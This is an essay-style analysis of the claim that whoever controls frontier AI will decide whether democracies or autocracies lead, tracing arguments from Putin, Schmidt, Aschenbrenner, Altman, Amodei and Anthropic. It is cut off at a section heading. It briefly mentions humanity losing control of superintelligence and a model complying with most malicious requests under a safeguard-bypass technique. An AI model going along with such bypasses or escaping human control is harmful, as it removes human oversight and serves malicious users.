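# Whether Control of Frontier AI Will Decide the Future of Liberal Democracy and the International Order

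## What the claim says and how it arose

The claim is that whoever controls the most advanced artificial intelligence will decide whether liberal democracies or authoritarian states lead the world in the coming century. Heads of AI companies, American officials and security analysts have argued versions of it since the late 2010s, and with more urgency since 2024. Many of them also predict that stakes this high will draw states into the making of AI far more deeply than ordinary commercial AI products would.

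Donald Trump has put the idea as "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the slogan as a sign that the story of a race with China has taken hold in the United States. Trump's slogan doesn't mention democracy. Company heads and analysts more often speak for democracies as a group, and it is easy in this argument to treat an American lead as a democratic one. The two are the same only as long as the United States remains a liberal democracy and uses its lead for its allies as well as for itself.

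### The terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a handful of companies build, but its exact definition is unsettled. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists definitions based on capability relative to other models, capability combined with the risk of severe harm, and the amount of computation used in training, along with the view that the term is hype. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines it by capability, sets no threshold for size or computation, and treats the boundary as moving with the technology. That definition fits the claim best. Under it, frontier status depends on how a model compares with its rivals, so a country whose models stop improving will soon drop off the frontier.

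As of December 2026, American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, build the strongest models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the public ranking cited in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Xiaomi, are some months behind.

Superintelligence means AI much more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Writers often discuss it alongside artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Rendall and colleagues define as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. They think superintelligence could follow soon after AGI and could be as far above humans as humans are above frogs.

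Training and running any of these models takes compute, meaning specialised chips and the computing work they do. Training produces model weights, the numbers that make up the model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that the weights capture what the model has learned, so whoever copies them has the model. Some developers publish their weights, and anyone with enough hardware can then run and alter these "open-weight" models. Distillation copies a model's abilities without access to its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes it as training a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Export controls restrict access to compute through legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment abroad. In this debate, the phrase nearly always refers to American limits on sales to China.

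A lead is the number of months by which one country's best models are ahead of another's. The difference in ability also depends on how fast models improve. If the abilities of the best models doubled every year, a three-month lead would be an edge of about 19 per cent; if they doubled every month, it would be a factor of eight. A decisive advantage is a superiority large enough to impose one's will on rivals, who cannot resist or catch up. Many countries have led in a technology without gaining the power to command others.

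Liberal democracy means government chosen in free elections and limited by individual rights, courts and a free press. The limits matter here as much as the elections, because a government with very good surveillance could keep holding votes while making those limits ineffective. The international order is the set of rules, institutions, alliances and balances of power that govern relations between states. A state can lead that order by writing technical standards and gathering allies, or by holding weapons that no other state can counter, and people who make the claim do not always specify which they mean.

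Two more terms describe possible responses by governments and companies. Soft nationalization means that a state gains more control over AI companies through contracts, security rules and pressure, without owning them. Pacing means slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up. A company or country that does this alone gives up some of its lead.

### Five steps

The claim gets from better models to a democratic or authoritarian century in five steps, and evidence could count against any of them.

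1. AI will transform military and economic power. Handier office software would not be enough. The change has to be large enough to reorder states, so the places to look are battlefields, cyberattacks and growth rates.
2. A country that leads in AI can turn its lead into dominance. Between a better model and power over a rival stand factories, armies, procurement offices and, where the rival is China or Russia, nuclear weapons.
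3. The leader can keep its lead. Theft, distillation, published weights and the plain hard work of competitors all push the other way.
4. It matters whether the leader is a democracy. For this to hold, a democracy must use dominance differently from a dictatorship, and must remain a democracy while it has that dominance.
5. Stakes this high will bring the state in. Governments would have to go beyond buying and regulating AI, and take a hand in how companies build, guard and share their strongest models.

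Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, reconstruct the strongest version of the argument from its holders' own writings and call it the dominance doctrine. According to this doctrine, once AI systems can do most of the work of improving AI, progress depends on the quality of the best available system rather than the number and skill of human researchers, so the country with the better system improves faster and the gap widens. Shortages of chips or energy might slow this down, though AI could also speed up the design and manufacture of chips. The leader then uses the same systems to develop weapons, such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, swarms of autonomous drones, and missile defences good enough to undo nuclear deterrence. At some point it can neutralise any rival quickly and with little harm to itself, and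 it can use that power, or the threat of it, to shut down every other AI programme.

In this version, runaway research produces a lead large enough for dominance, and dominance then protects the lead. Without runaway research, the ability to dominate and the ability to stay ahead both weaken. Much of the dispute therefore depends on a seemingly technical question, whether AI can automate its own improvement.

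The doctrine also assumes that the people who build a superintelligence can keep it under their control, a premise the five steps leave out. Amadori and colleagues identify this assumption as the point of disagreement with what they call the extinction doctrine, whose holders expect progress to be about as fast but expect humanity to lose control of the result. In that case, it hardly matters which laboratory gets there first.

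A long argument of this kind is less likely to be true than any one of its steps. Someone who gives each of the first four steps an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together about a 41 per cent chance. That may still justify a policy if the stakes are as large as the claim's holders believe. Most public statements of the claim, however, sound certain.

The prediction about the state is somewhat separate from the rest of the claim, because governments act on what their leaders believe is at stake. Washington and Beijing could both take firm control of their AI companies even if a lead in AI turned out to confer very little power.

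### Who "controls" it

The word "controls" has at least five meanings in this debate, and the claim changes with each. Suppose Claude Fable 5.2 and its successors stay the best models in the world for some years.

If control belongs to the country where the laboratory is based, the United States controls frontier AI, because Anthropic is an American company. The claim then predicts an international order led by the United States. "Control" usually has this meaning in discussions of an AI race and in rankings that compare American and Chinese models. This meaning is the easiest to measure but the least informative, because it doesn't specify what anyone in Washington can do with the model.

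If control belongs to the company, Anthropic's managers have it, since they choose which customers to serve, at what price and for which purposes. An article in Just Security emphasized this power, arguing that private firms own most AI infrastructure and so are well placed to decide which states and companies may use it to develop, train or deploy AI systems. On this reading, the future of democracy depends partly on unelected people. It then matters more that the laws of the company's home country bind the company than that the country holds elections.

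If control belongs to the government, the question is what officials can order companies to do. They already have some say over who can use the models. In July 2026 the American government's "unpredictable approach" to granting access to Fable and to OpenAI's Sol was driving some customers towards Chinese open-weight models, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*. But deciding who gets access is a much weaker power than directing what a company builds. If this kind of control is what counts, state involvement is a condition for the rest of the claim rather than a consequence of the high stakes, because a government that cannot direct the model cannot turn it into national power.

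A government, though, is made up of many people, and ministries, legislators, judges and generals can all refuse an order. If one president could personally direct Fable's successors, and those systems ran the army and the police, the president might not need their cooperation. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described such a force in his June 2024 essay series, Situational Awareness, in which obedient machines serve a single political leader with no risk of a coup or a popular revolt. He was writing about dictators, but the mechanism doesn't depend on how the leader came to office, and an elected president with the same force could end elections. If control means this kind of personal command, a country could win the AI race as a democracy and then cease to be one.

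The last meaning is physical possession of the weights. If a foreign intelligence service copied Fable's weights, Anthropic would still have its model and the United States would still top every ranking, but the thief would have the same model. Publication spreads possession further. Moonshot made the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro public on 4 November 2026, and Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, ranks it first among open-weight models. No one, including Moonshot, can recall those copies. However, a holder with few chips can run few copies. Under this meaning, the claim depends on security and compute, and who trained the best model matters much less.

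Different actors can have control in these different senses at the same time. For example, an American company might have the best model, the American government might have little say over it, and a Chinese agency might have a stolen copy.

### From Putin's remark to 2024

Almost everyone in this debate quotes a sentence from the "science lesson" Vladimir Putin gave Russian pupils on 1 September 2017 for the start of the school year. Putin called AI the future of all humankind and said, "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world," as Meyer (2017) reported for Fortune in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*. The rest of the remark is quoted less often, but it makes the whole as much a warning about monopoly as a call to race. According to AP's *Putin* (2017), the Russian president also called it "strongly undesirable"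 for anyone to win a monopoly and promised that Russia would share its know-how.

Two months earlier, China had published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cited the plan and Putin's remark as signs of growing rhetoric about an AI "arms race". The political scientist Michael Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), credited Putin with moving AI from the laboratory to the forefront of international politics.

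Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, did more than most in the United States to turn the slogan into a programme. In August 2020 he and the Harvard scholar Graham Allison wrote in *Is China Beating the US to AI Supremacy?* that China might overtake the United States in applying AI within the decade, and called the competition a race that America "can and must win" (Allison and Schmidt, 2020). Schmidt was by then chairing the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a bipartisan body of 15 members that Congress had set up through a defence act. Its final report, published on 1 March 2021, was 756 pages long according to *U.S. ‘Not Prepared To Defend Or Compete’ With China On AI* (TWZ, 2021).

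The covering letter, *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, contains most of the later argument. In it, Schmidt and Work told Congress and the president that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They described China as a peer in many areas of AI and called the contest "a values competition", pointing to the Chinese state's use of AI for surveillance and repression. They expected AI tools to be weapons of first resort in future conflicts. But they were undecided about who would have the technology. They wrote that AI was often open-source and spreading rapidly, but also worried that only a few big companies and powerful states would have the resources for the largest breakthroughs. Most people who make the claim today hold the second view.

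In their letter, Schmidt and Work also called for state involvement, though with the state as funder, customer and organiser and companies as partners. They asked for a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House, a new academy to train digital staff for government, and $40 billion for AI research. They suggested perhaps $35 billion more for chip factories, because a single plant 110 miles from China made the vast majority of the most advanced chips.

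Schmidt restated the case for a general readership in *The AI revolution and strategic competition with China*, an essay that Project Syndicate published on 30 August 2021. Schmidt argued that successful adoption of AI would "determine which countries set the rules for the coming century". A country can adopt AI well without building the best models, and the essay describes influence over standards and norms, which falls short of command over rivals. To gain that influence, Schmidt proposed working through NATO, the G7 and the Quad (the United States, India, Japan and Australia), along with a coalition of developed democracies that would coordinate on research, export controls and talent. Schmidt also wanted to keep working with China on health care and climate change.

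Earlier writers had looked a decade ahead and considered AI across the whole economy. Aschenbrenner's essays of June 2024 focused on superintelligence. He expected AGI around 2027 and argued that whoever reached superintelligence first would have a decisive military advantage, perhaps with a lead of only months. The Commission had wanted the state to provide money and coordination, but Aschenbrenner wanted the AI laboratories secured against Chinese theft and working with the intelligence services and the military, because superintelligence was "a matter of national security". His essays brought all five steps together in one text, each in its strongest form, and much of the later debate, among both critics and allies, has started from them.

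A month later Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, brought a milder version to a much larger public. His article *Who will control the future of AI?*, published in the Washington Post on 25 July 2024, described two futures: one in which the United States and its allies spread the technology's benefits and open up access to it, and another in which authoritarian governments and movements use it to "cement and expand their power". "There is no third option," Altman wrote. He cited China's 2030 target and Putin's remark, but changed Putin's "whoever" to "the country that wins the AI race", which defined control as national.

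Altman wanted an American-led coalition and four kinds of action. Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*, summarised the four for Fortune as better security, far more data centres and power plants, clear rules on chip exports and foreign investment, and new institutions to set global norms. Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024) shows that by security he mainly meant stopping hackers from stealing model weights and training data. He suggested the International Atomic Energy Agency and ICANN, the body that coordinates internet addresses, as models for the institutions. He told Axios that he did not see "the level of seriousness that this warrants" in Washington.

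OpenAI stood to gain from the data centres and power plants that Altman wanted government to help build, and from a public that saw its products as the democratic side of a contest, though that does not make his argument wrong. His choice of exactly two futures is a weaker point, since it leaves out a world in which several countries have comparable models, or in which a democracy misuses its own. Altman also wrote that authoritarian states, once in the lead, would "force" American companies to hand over user data. He assumes here that a lead would give those states the power to compel, but the step from lead to dominance is the hardest part of the claim to establish.

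By the end of 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI, as quoted by Rendall and colleagues. Three years earlier, Schmidt's commission had asked for an academy and a research budget.

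## The case that democracies must hold the lead

A Manhattan Project for AI makes sense only if coming second would be a disaster, not just a commercial disappointment. People who expect a disaster give four reasons for holding the lead. It might give democracies military superiority, keep dictators from gaining a means of repression that needs no human enforcers, determine who writes the world's rules for AI, and allow time to make the technology safe. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued the military and safety points most forcefully in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of Situational Awareness. Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, have since developed the other two more fully.

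### Military superiority

Aschenbrenner grants that democracies could fall behind in hypersonic missiles or stealth and make up for it elsewhere. Superintelligence is different, he argues, because it would produce all the other technologies. He pictures billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much smarter than the best human, working day and night, and expects them to make a century of military progress in under a decade. At that speed, an army would go from horses and rifles to modern tank formations in a couple of years, to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years after that, and then to stealth aircraft.

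Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show what a technological gap does in battle. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and had dug in. The American-led coalition barely matched it in numbers, although attackers normally want three to five times as many troops as entrenched defenders. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had between 20,000 and 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as guided munitions, sensors, tank sights and early stealth, and stresses that none of it was "godlike". He concludes that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be just as decisive.

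The comparison works for leads of that size. A century of progress in a decade is a tenfold speed-up, so a country two or three years ahead would have weapons 20 or 30 years better. At the same rate, though, a four-month lead equals a little over three years of ordinary progress, and few people would expect an army to collapse in 100 hours against an enemy three years ahead. For short leads, Aschenbrenner argues that if AI takes over AI research, a few months might separate roughly human-level systems from far superhuman ones. The first superhuman systems might be enough to defeat an enemy by themselves, for example by hacking that shuts down older militaries, or through small drone swarms that threaten every enemy leader with instant death. So a lead of months matters militarily mainly if AI research does accelerate that sharply.

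The coalition also won with equipment that factories had already built and crews had trained on. Aschenbrenner answers that AI will solve robotics as well, that robot factories will multiply, and that growth of tens of per cent a year will leave the lagging country's economy far behind within a decade. He may be right, but that would still give the rival years to respond.

China and Russia have nuclear weapons, which Iraq did not, but Aschenbrenner thinks the advantage would hold even against them. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines and the mobile launchers, millions of mouse-sized drones could slip behind enemy lines and sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories could turn out thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. He cites Iran's attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which the defenders stopped "99%". At that rate three missiles would still land, and if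 they carried nuclear warheads, that prospect would deter most governments. Missile defence would have to be close to perfect, or the leader would have to find and disable nearly all the launchers beforehand, and be sure that it had.

Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* makes a more cautious version of the nuclear argument. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter": millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He is not "totally sure" that nuclear deterrence would hold against a country that controlled such models. The models might track submarines, manipulate the people who run nuclear forces, or attack the satellites that detect launches. They might also take over a country through surveillance and propaganda alone, so that its leaders never face a clear moment at which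 to threaten a nuclear reply. Amodei allows that none of this may be feasible but says the stakes are too high to rely on that. His doubt is a good reason for a government to guard against falling behind, but no reason for it to expect that its own lead would let it disarm anyone.

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) makes an argument that doesn't depend on superintelligence. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together on its own. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, *2028* argues, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. This is the best supported of the military claims because the capability already exists.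 But this kind of advantage shrinks as defenders fix the vulnerabilities, and the Firefox repairs protect everyone who uses the browser, including people in China.

### Repression without human enforcers

Every dictator so far has needed soldiers, police officers and informers, some of whom refuse to carry out the worst orders. Anthropic and Amodei argue that powerful AI could remove this limit. Amodei thinks a government might be able to read all the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with it, including people who have never said so openly. A personal AI agent could use what it had learned about someone over years to shape their opinions on the government's behalf.

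Aschenbrenner describes an extreme case in which millions of robots would police the streets and AIs loyal to a dictator would assess each citizen for dissent, aided by near-perfect lie detection. Past dictatorships all ended, through defeat, revolt, coups or the failings of the people who ran them. A dictatorship with these tools could remove nearly all of those threats, and its rule, along with whatever beliefs it imposed, could become permanent.

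Aschenbrenner's reason for preferring democracy is unusual in this debate. He says he believes in freedom and democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are, not just because "our values are better", and he quotes Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes: "time has upset many fighting faiths." Societies need competition, experiment and ways of correcting errors because they get important things wrong. A dictatorship that no one can overthrow would end this process of correction. That should trouble even someone who thinks fairly well of the Chinese government's present policies, because the objection is to making any policies irreversible.

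The same reasoning counts against anyone who could make their rule permanent, including an elected president. Aschenbrenner writes of a "terrible temptation" to use such power, but his answer is mainly a hope that Americans will rely on the wisdom of those who framed their constitution. Amodei is more specific, and he ranks democracies that are competitive in AI second among the actors he fears, after the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of both other undemocratic countries with large data centres and AI companies like his own. He would have democracies use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their adversaries. He therefore rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home altogether, and urges extreme caution over fully autonomous weapons, because one person or a handful could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

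It is less clear that an American lead would prevent repression in China. A state can watch its own citizens with a model that is good enough for the job, even if it isn't the best in the world. Amodei concedes most of this, writing that even if several powers had comparable AI and none could overpower the others, each could still repress its own population, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. To help the people living under such a government, the leading country would have to use its lead to withhold the chips that run the system or to put pressure on the regime. A lead helps more directly in third countries, since Anthropic says that China's exports of surveillance technology have already helped other autocrats stifle dissent.

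### Who writes the rules

Anthropic expects the kind of government that hosts the strongest AI to have a large say in the rules for using it, and expects those rules to affect how safe AI is and whom it benefits. "Rules" has two meanings here, and people who make this argument tend not to distinguish them.

One argument for democracies holding the lead is that AI systems "are a reflection of the societies that build them", as Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) told a House committee. He said AI from authoritarian countries would be inescapably "imbued with authoritarianism", whatever its individual builders wanted. A Chinese model that refuses to discuss subjects the Party censors is an obvious example. But the claim that democracies will build better AI for everybody is more of a hope, because their companies also answer to investors and governments.

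The other is technical standards. Ben Buchanan, Joe Biden's former special adviser on AI, and Tantum Collins, a former National Security Council official, compare AI with electric-vehicle charging, which needed agreed standards across countries. In *The AI Grand Bargain* (2025), they warn that if Washington doesn't take the lead, China's security apparatus might shape global standards to fit its censorship rules.

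*Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, an essay in AI Frontiers, objects that people who expect one side to pull decisively ahead assume American values will spread by themselves if America wins the technical race, which leaves Washington little need to think about how its values bear on its AI strategy. The objection seems right about derivative versions of the argument, but Buchanan and Collins describe work that somebody has to do in standards bodies and with allies. That work depends at least as much on how many countries use American systems as on which country has the best one. In Anthropic's pessimistic scenario for 2028, cheap, slightly inferior Chinese models win Beijing influence over large markets.

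### Time to make it safe

Aschenbrenner also wants a lead because he fears the technology itself. He expects a period in which AI improves AI faster than anyone can check the results, and thinks a careful developer might want to delay for six months during it or give a large share of its compute to safety research. A country two years ahead could delay for six months and still be 18 months ahead, but he thinks a country only two months ahead would race through with no margin for safety, for fear of its rival.

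He doubts that a treaty could provide the same breathing space. Arms control in the 1980s was stable because the United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. If a few months' lead in AI could be decisive, a secret crash programme would be too tempting. Amodei gave a similar answer when ChinaTalk asked how he could fear a race and still support export controls. He said that if the two countries are neck and neck at every stage, nothing will stop either from pushing on, because the economic and military value is so great.

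Anthropic notes that, as of 2025, only 3 of the 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. It also cites a finding by the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests under a common technique for getting round safeguards, against 8 per cent for American reference models. These figures are a reason to prefer that American laboratories reach dangerous capabilities first, but they don't show that being ahead makes a company careful. American companies also compete with one another, and a lead over China doesn't reduce that pressure.

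A lead can also provoke the danger it is meant to prevent. Aschenbrenner himself expects that, before anyone is irreversibly ahead, there will be a strong incentive to disable the other side's computing clusters. To prevent such an attack, he would have Washington offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in exchange for rules on safety and against proliferation. This might well keep the peace, but it would leave the Party in power and would not guarantee that Chinese citizens escape the permanent dictatorship he describes a few pages earlier.

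### The coalition and the two scenarios

Amodei had already turned these concerns into a strategy in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay mostly about the good AI could do. He sees no strong reason to think that AI will inherently favour democracy, so he thinks democracies have to secure that outcome themselves. A coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even if only a temporary one, by protecting its supply chain, scaling up quickly, and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would then use military superiority as the stick and, as the carrot, share AI's benefits with countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy, much as the United States offered civilian nuclear technology under Atoms for Peace in the 1950s. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would find it better to accept the same bargain than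 to keep competing. He calls the best result an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Cold War ended.

Three months later Amodei (2025) put the case to the incoming Trump administration in the Wall Street Journal, calling for strong export controls and describing a chance to gain a "historic advantage" for the United States and the free world. By January 2026 his aims had grown. He wrote that the coalition should be able to contain autocracies and limit their abuses of AI, and he raised the possibility that autocracy is unacceptable once powerful AI exists. Beijing would find Aschenbrenner's offer of non-interference easier to accept. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls the coalition strategy "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to American security interests. His objection is part of the wider argument that the race itself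 is the danger.

Anthropic's paper of May 2026 makes the plan more concrete. It divides the competition into four fronts:

- intelligence, or which countries develop the most capable models;
- domestic adoption, or which countries put AI to work best in business and government;
- global distribution, or whose chips, data centres and models the world economy runs on;
- resilience, or which countries stay politically stable while AI changes their economies.

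Anthropic considers intelligence the most important front, because better models also win customers and do the most to shift power between states. It accepts that a country with slightly weaker models could come out ahead by adopting them faster and selling them more cheaply. It says it won't focus on resilience, which is unfortunate because that front matters most to whether democracies stay democratic.

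In the first of the paper's two scenarios for 2028, Washington has tightened its chip controls and stopped most smuggling and distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the gap is growing. When American laboratories release a much more capable model, China has no comparable model until 2029 or 2030. Most of the world runs on American AI, and scientists keep moving to where the most advanced AI is built. The lead makes the United States a more attractive partner, and the larger coalition strengthens the lead. Beijing has reasons to cooperate on AI governance and trade.

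In the other scenario, Washington has loosened its controls or failed to enforce them, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Beijing puts them to use faster across its economy and armed forces, Chinese military hackers gain access to critical infrastructure in most countries, and data centres built by Huawei and Alibaba serve the cheaper markets. Anthropic's summary of the paper calls this outcome an "authoritarian triumph" in which Chinese companies may even overtake American ones, but in the scenario itself China remains slightly behind and succeeds through adoption. The gap is also about the same as the one Anthropic reports today, which it puts at "at least several months". The paper is therefore in effect arguing that the present lead is too small to bring the benefits its supporters expect, and that merely keeping it at that size would be a kind of defeat.

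Anthropic also says that calling the competition a "race" can give the false impression of a finish line, after which one side has conclusively won. It expects an ongoing contest for advantage. Aschenbrenner expects something much closer to a finish, in which a lead of a couple of years brings complete dominance and then a settlement on the winner's terms. If there is a finish line, a government could justify enormous sacrifices and risks for a few years to reach it. Without one, it has to be able to sustain the effort indefinitely, and a temporary setback is not fatal.

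Anthropic isn't entirely consistent about whether the contest has a finish line. It writes of a possible "once-in-a-generation opportunity" to secure a lead and of a window that may close, which seems to imply one. It argues that an early advantage compounds because more compute allows more experiments, which yield better algorithms, and because models will increasingly help build their successors. If the compounding is strong enough, the contest would in practice end.

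### Building a lead in order to spend it

Ben Buchanan takes a position between these two. He argues on the podcast described in GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan* that the United States should build a technological lead over China and then use it to prioritise safety. ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, sums up part of his view as the idea that leadership in compute provides time but not safety.

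Buchanan and Collins argue in *Foreign Affairs* that holding the lead would avert the risk that authoritarian states use AI to reshape the global order. They describe other risks as harder to address, including a lone user who engineers a deadly pathogen, catastrophic accidents caused by systems that do things their makers never intended, and mass unemployment. A lead over China could give a government time to deal with these, but the government would still have to act, and they want it to work much more closely with the companies so that it can.

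They also doubt that invention is enough. Britain and France invented the tank in the First World War, they write, but suffered heavily in the Second because Germany was the first to master its use. American companies could likewise build the best models while the Pentagon failed to adopt them. Their concern about slow adoption is in some tension with Anthropic's prediction that a regime with a new military capability could deploy it in weeks.

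In *The Bitter Struggle*, Buchanan and Collins (2026) see the deepest challenge in the conflict that AI will force within democracies, between security and liberty and between speed and caution. They treat the contest with autocracy as the lesser problem. According to GZERO Media's *Can the US beat China at AI?*, Buchanan wants Washington to stay ahead in innovation, use its advantage for national security, and keep AI from concentrating too much power in companies and the state. He also suspects that China is dangerously overconfident about its ability to control the technology.

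It is hard to decide when to use a lead to pause. A government that is six months ahead and pauses for six months loses its whole lead, so it will always be tempted to wait until it is further ahead. Aschenbrenner proposes a lead of about two years, most of which would remain after the six-month delay he has in mind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) has since asked companies to slow down without giving up the American lead.

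### "Whoever wins AI wins"

The Trump administration's case leaves out most of this. According to Mint's *America versus China*, Trump called the proposal to slow down a "sick conspiracy", although Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed it. Beijing answered his slogan by warning that "confrontation and vicious competition" would make AI hard to govern.

In June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that America's biggest risk on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On 8 September he told a Breitbart News event, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," and said that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away (The Straits Times, *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*). He included the defence budget in this, and NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome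 Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* reports that he said the same of Israel's missile shield. He drew a conclusion that Amodei resists: "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause."

This is the most extreme form of the military mechanism, and Bessent did not explain how an AI lead would make an existing army worthless. The Straits Times noted that his remarks seemed aimed at Americans who object to large data centres near their homes. Trump had warned in late August that the backlash against such projects risked giving China the upper hand.

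Bessent accepts one part of the safety argument. During the Beijing summit in May, he said China wanted to discuss guardrails only because America was ahead, Lawder (2026) reported for Reuters in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He may be right, but a government that is behind can also use talks to slow the leader down, so China's interest does little to confirm his explanation. Almost nothing in the administration's argument depends on America being a democracy.

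### Who profits from the argument

Many people who argue that democracies must lead in AI would profit from the policies they recommend. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this kind of argument back to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg, questioned by senators after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, warned that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post that read "America Must Win the AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the "single greatest risk of AI" in an essay against safety regulation. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer it was an "open secret" in Washington that you can "attach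 the word China to anything and you can get it done."

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in this argument. In its paper, it asks Congress to make clear that distillation attacks are illegal and asks the government to promote American AI abroad. Both measures would help it compete with cheaper Chinese rivals. It published the paper on 14 May 2026, while Trump's delegation was in Beijing, and The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never* calls the timing "no coincidence". PitchBook's analysts, quoted by Mint, dismiss the big laboratories' safety appeals as "tactical market strategies". Buchanan advises Anthropic, as he and Collins disclose in their article.

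Still, the companies don't all gain from the same policies. Export controls cost Nvidia sales, and some supporters of selling chips to China say America wins by spreading its technology there. Amodei compares such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings. People cite the race to argue both for and against the same controls, so the fact that someone profits from talking about it is weak evidence about whether it is real. Anthropic has also borne some cost for its position. Tarun Chhabra (2025), who works on national security policy at the company, told senators that it had restricted its own sales in September 2025 in a way that no other frontier developer had.

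People's motives for making a claim matter most when outsiders can't check it. No one can yet test whether a superintelligence could find every nuclear submarine, whereas anyone can count the bugs that Firefox fixed. On the submarine question, the views of people whose companies are worth more if the answer is yes deserve less weight.

### A lead in what?

In *The Race to What?*, an essay on Amodei's September proposal, Stefan Bauschard (2026) accepts that democracies need to keep up. He agrees that the United States can't stop while China continues, and that it needs drones and cyber defences able to counter Chinese ones. But he objects that Amodei never says what a Chinese "lead" would be a lead in, how large it would have to be, or how long it would last. Different countries might be ahead in benchmark scores, cyber offence, robotics, manufacturing, and the use of AI in hospitals and schools.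 An American company could release the best model in September and a Chinese company could overtake it in October, without either country's army becoming stronger.

Bauschard argues that the difference in capability that matters is one that changes what one side can do to the other. His example is a Chinese system that could attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways that American systems could neither detect nor recover from. That would be a serious advantage regardless of whose models ranked highest on benchmarks. Showing that a lead matters would require evidence that it holds up outside benchmarks, survives the other side's countermeasures, and lasts beyond the next model release.

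The criticism is fair to the passage Bauschard quotes, in which Amodei agrees with Bessent and says that Chinese projects would be able to dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones. It is less fair to the longer texts, since Aschenbrenner wants a lead of about two years on superintelligence and Anthropic asks for 12 to 24 months in model capability plus wide adoption. But the mechanisms need different kinds of lead. The military dominance Aschenbrenner describes needs years of advantage, or months during runaway research, along with factories to build the weapons. Setting standards depends more on customers and allies than on having the best model. A lead improves safety only if it is long enough to allow time for safety work and the leader uses it that way. Governments may be able to use AI for repression at home without any lead.

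Bauschard and Amodei disagree less than the tone of the essay suggests, but they do disagree about whether parity is safe. Bauschard wants democracies to have enough capability to deter aggression, and thinks an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think it is running out of time and prompt it to act against Taiwan or the American AI effort. Amodei accepts that drones can counter drones and that cyber defence will improve, but says these defences will work only with comparably powerful AI behind them. He also doesn't expect a balance to last, because he thinks AI research may become self-accelerating. If he is right, a policy of parity is much riskier than it sounds. If improvement is slower, or if followers can go on copying leaders as cheaply as they do now, parity is both safer and harder to avoid.

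## The argument that such stakes will bring in the state

If AI research becomes self-accelerating, a few companies, mostly in and around San Francisco, will run the programme that decides the balance of power. Many people doubt that the US government would let them, but they disagree about what it would do instead. Their predictions range from buying the companies' products on strict terms to merging the companies into a modern Manhattan Project.

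### Chatbots, fighter jets and warheads

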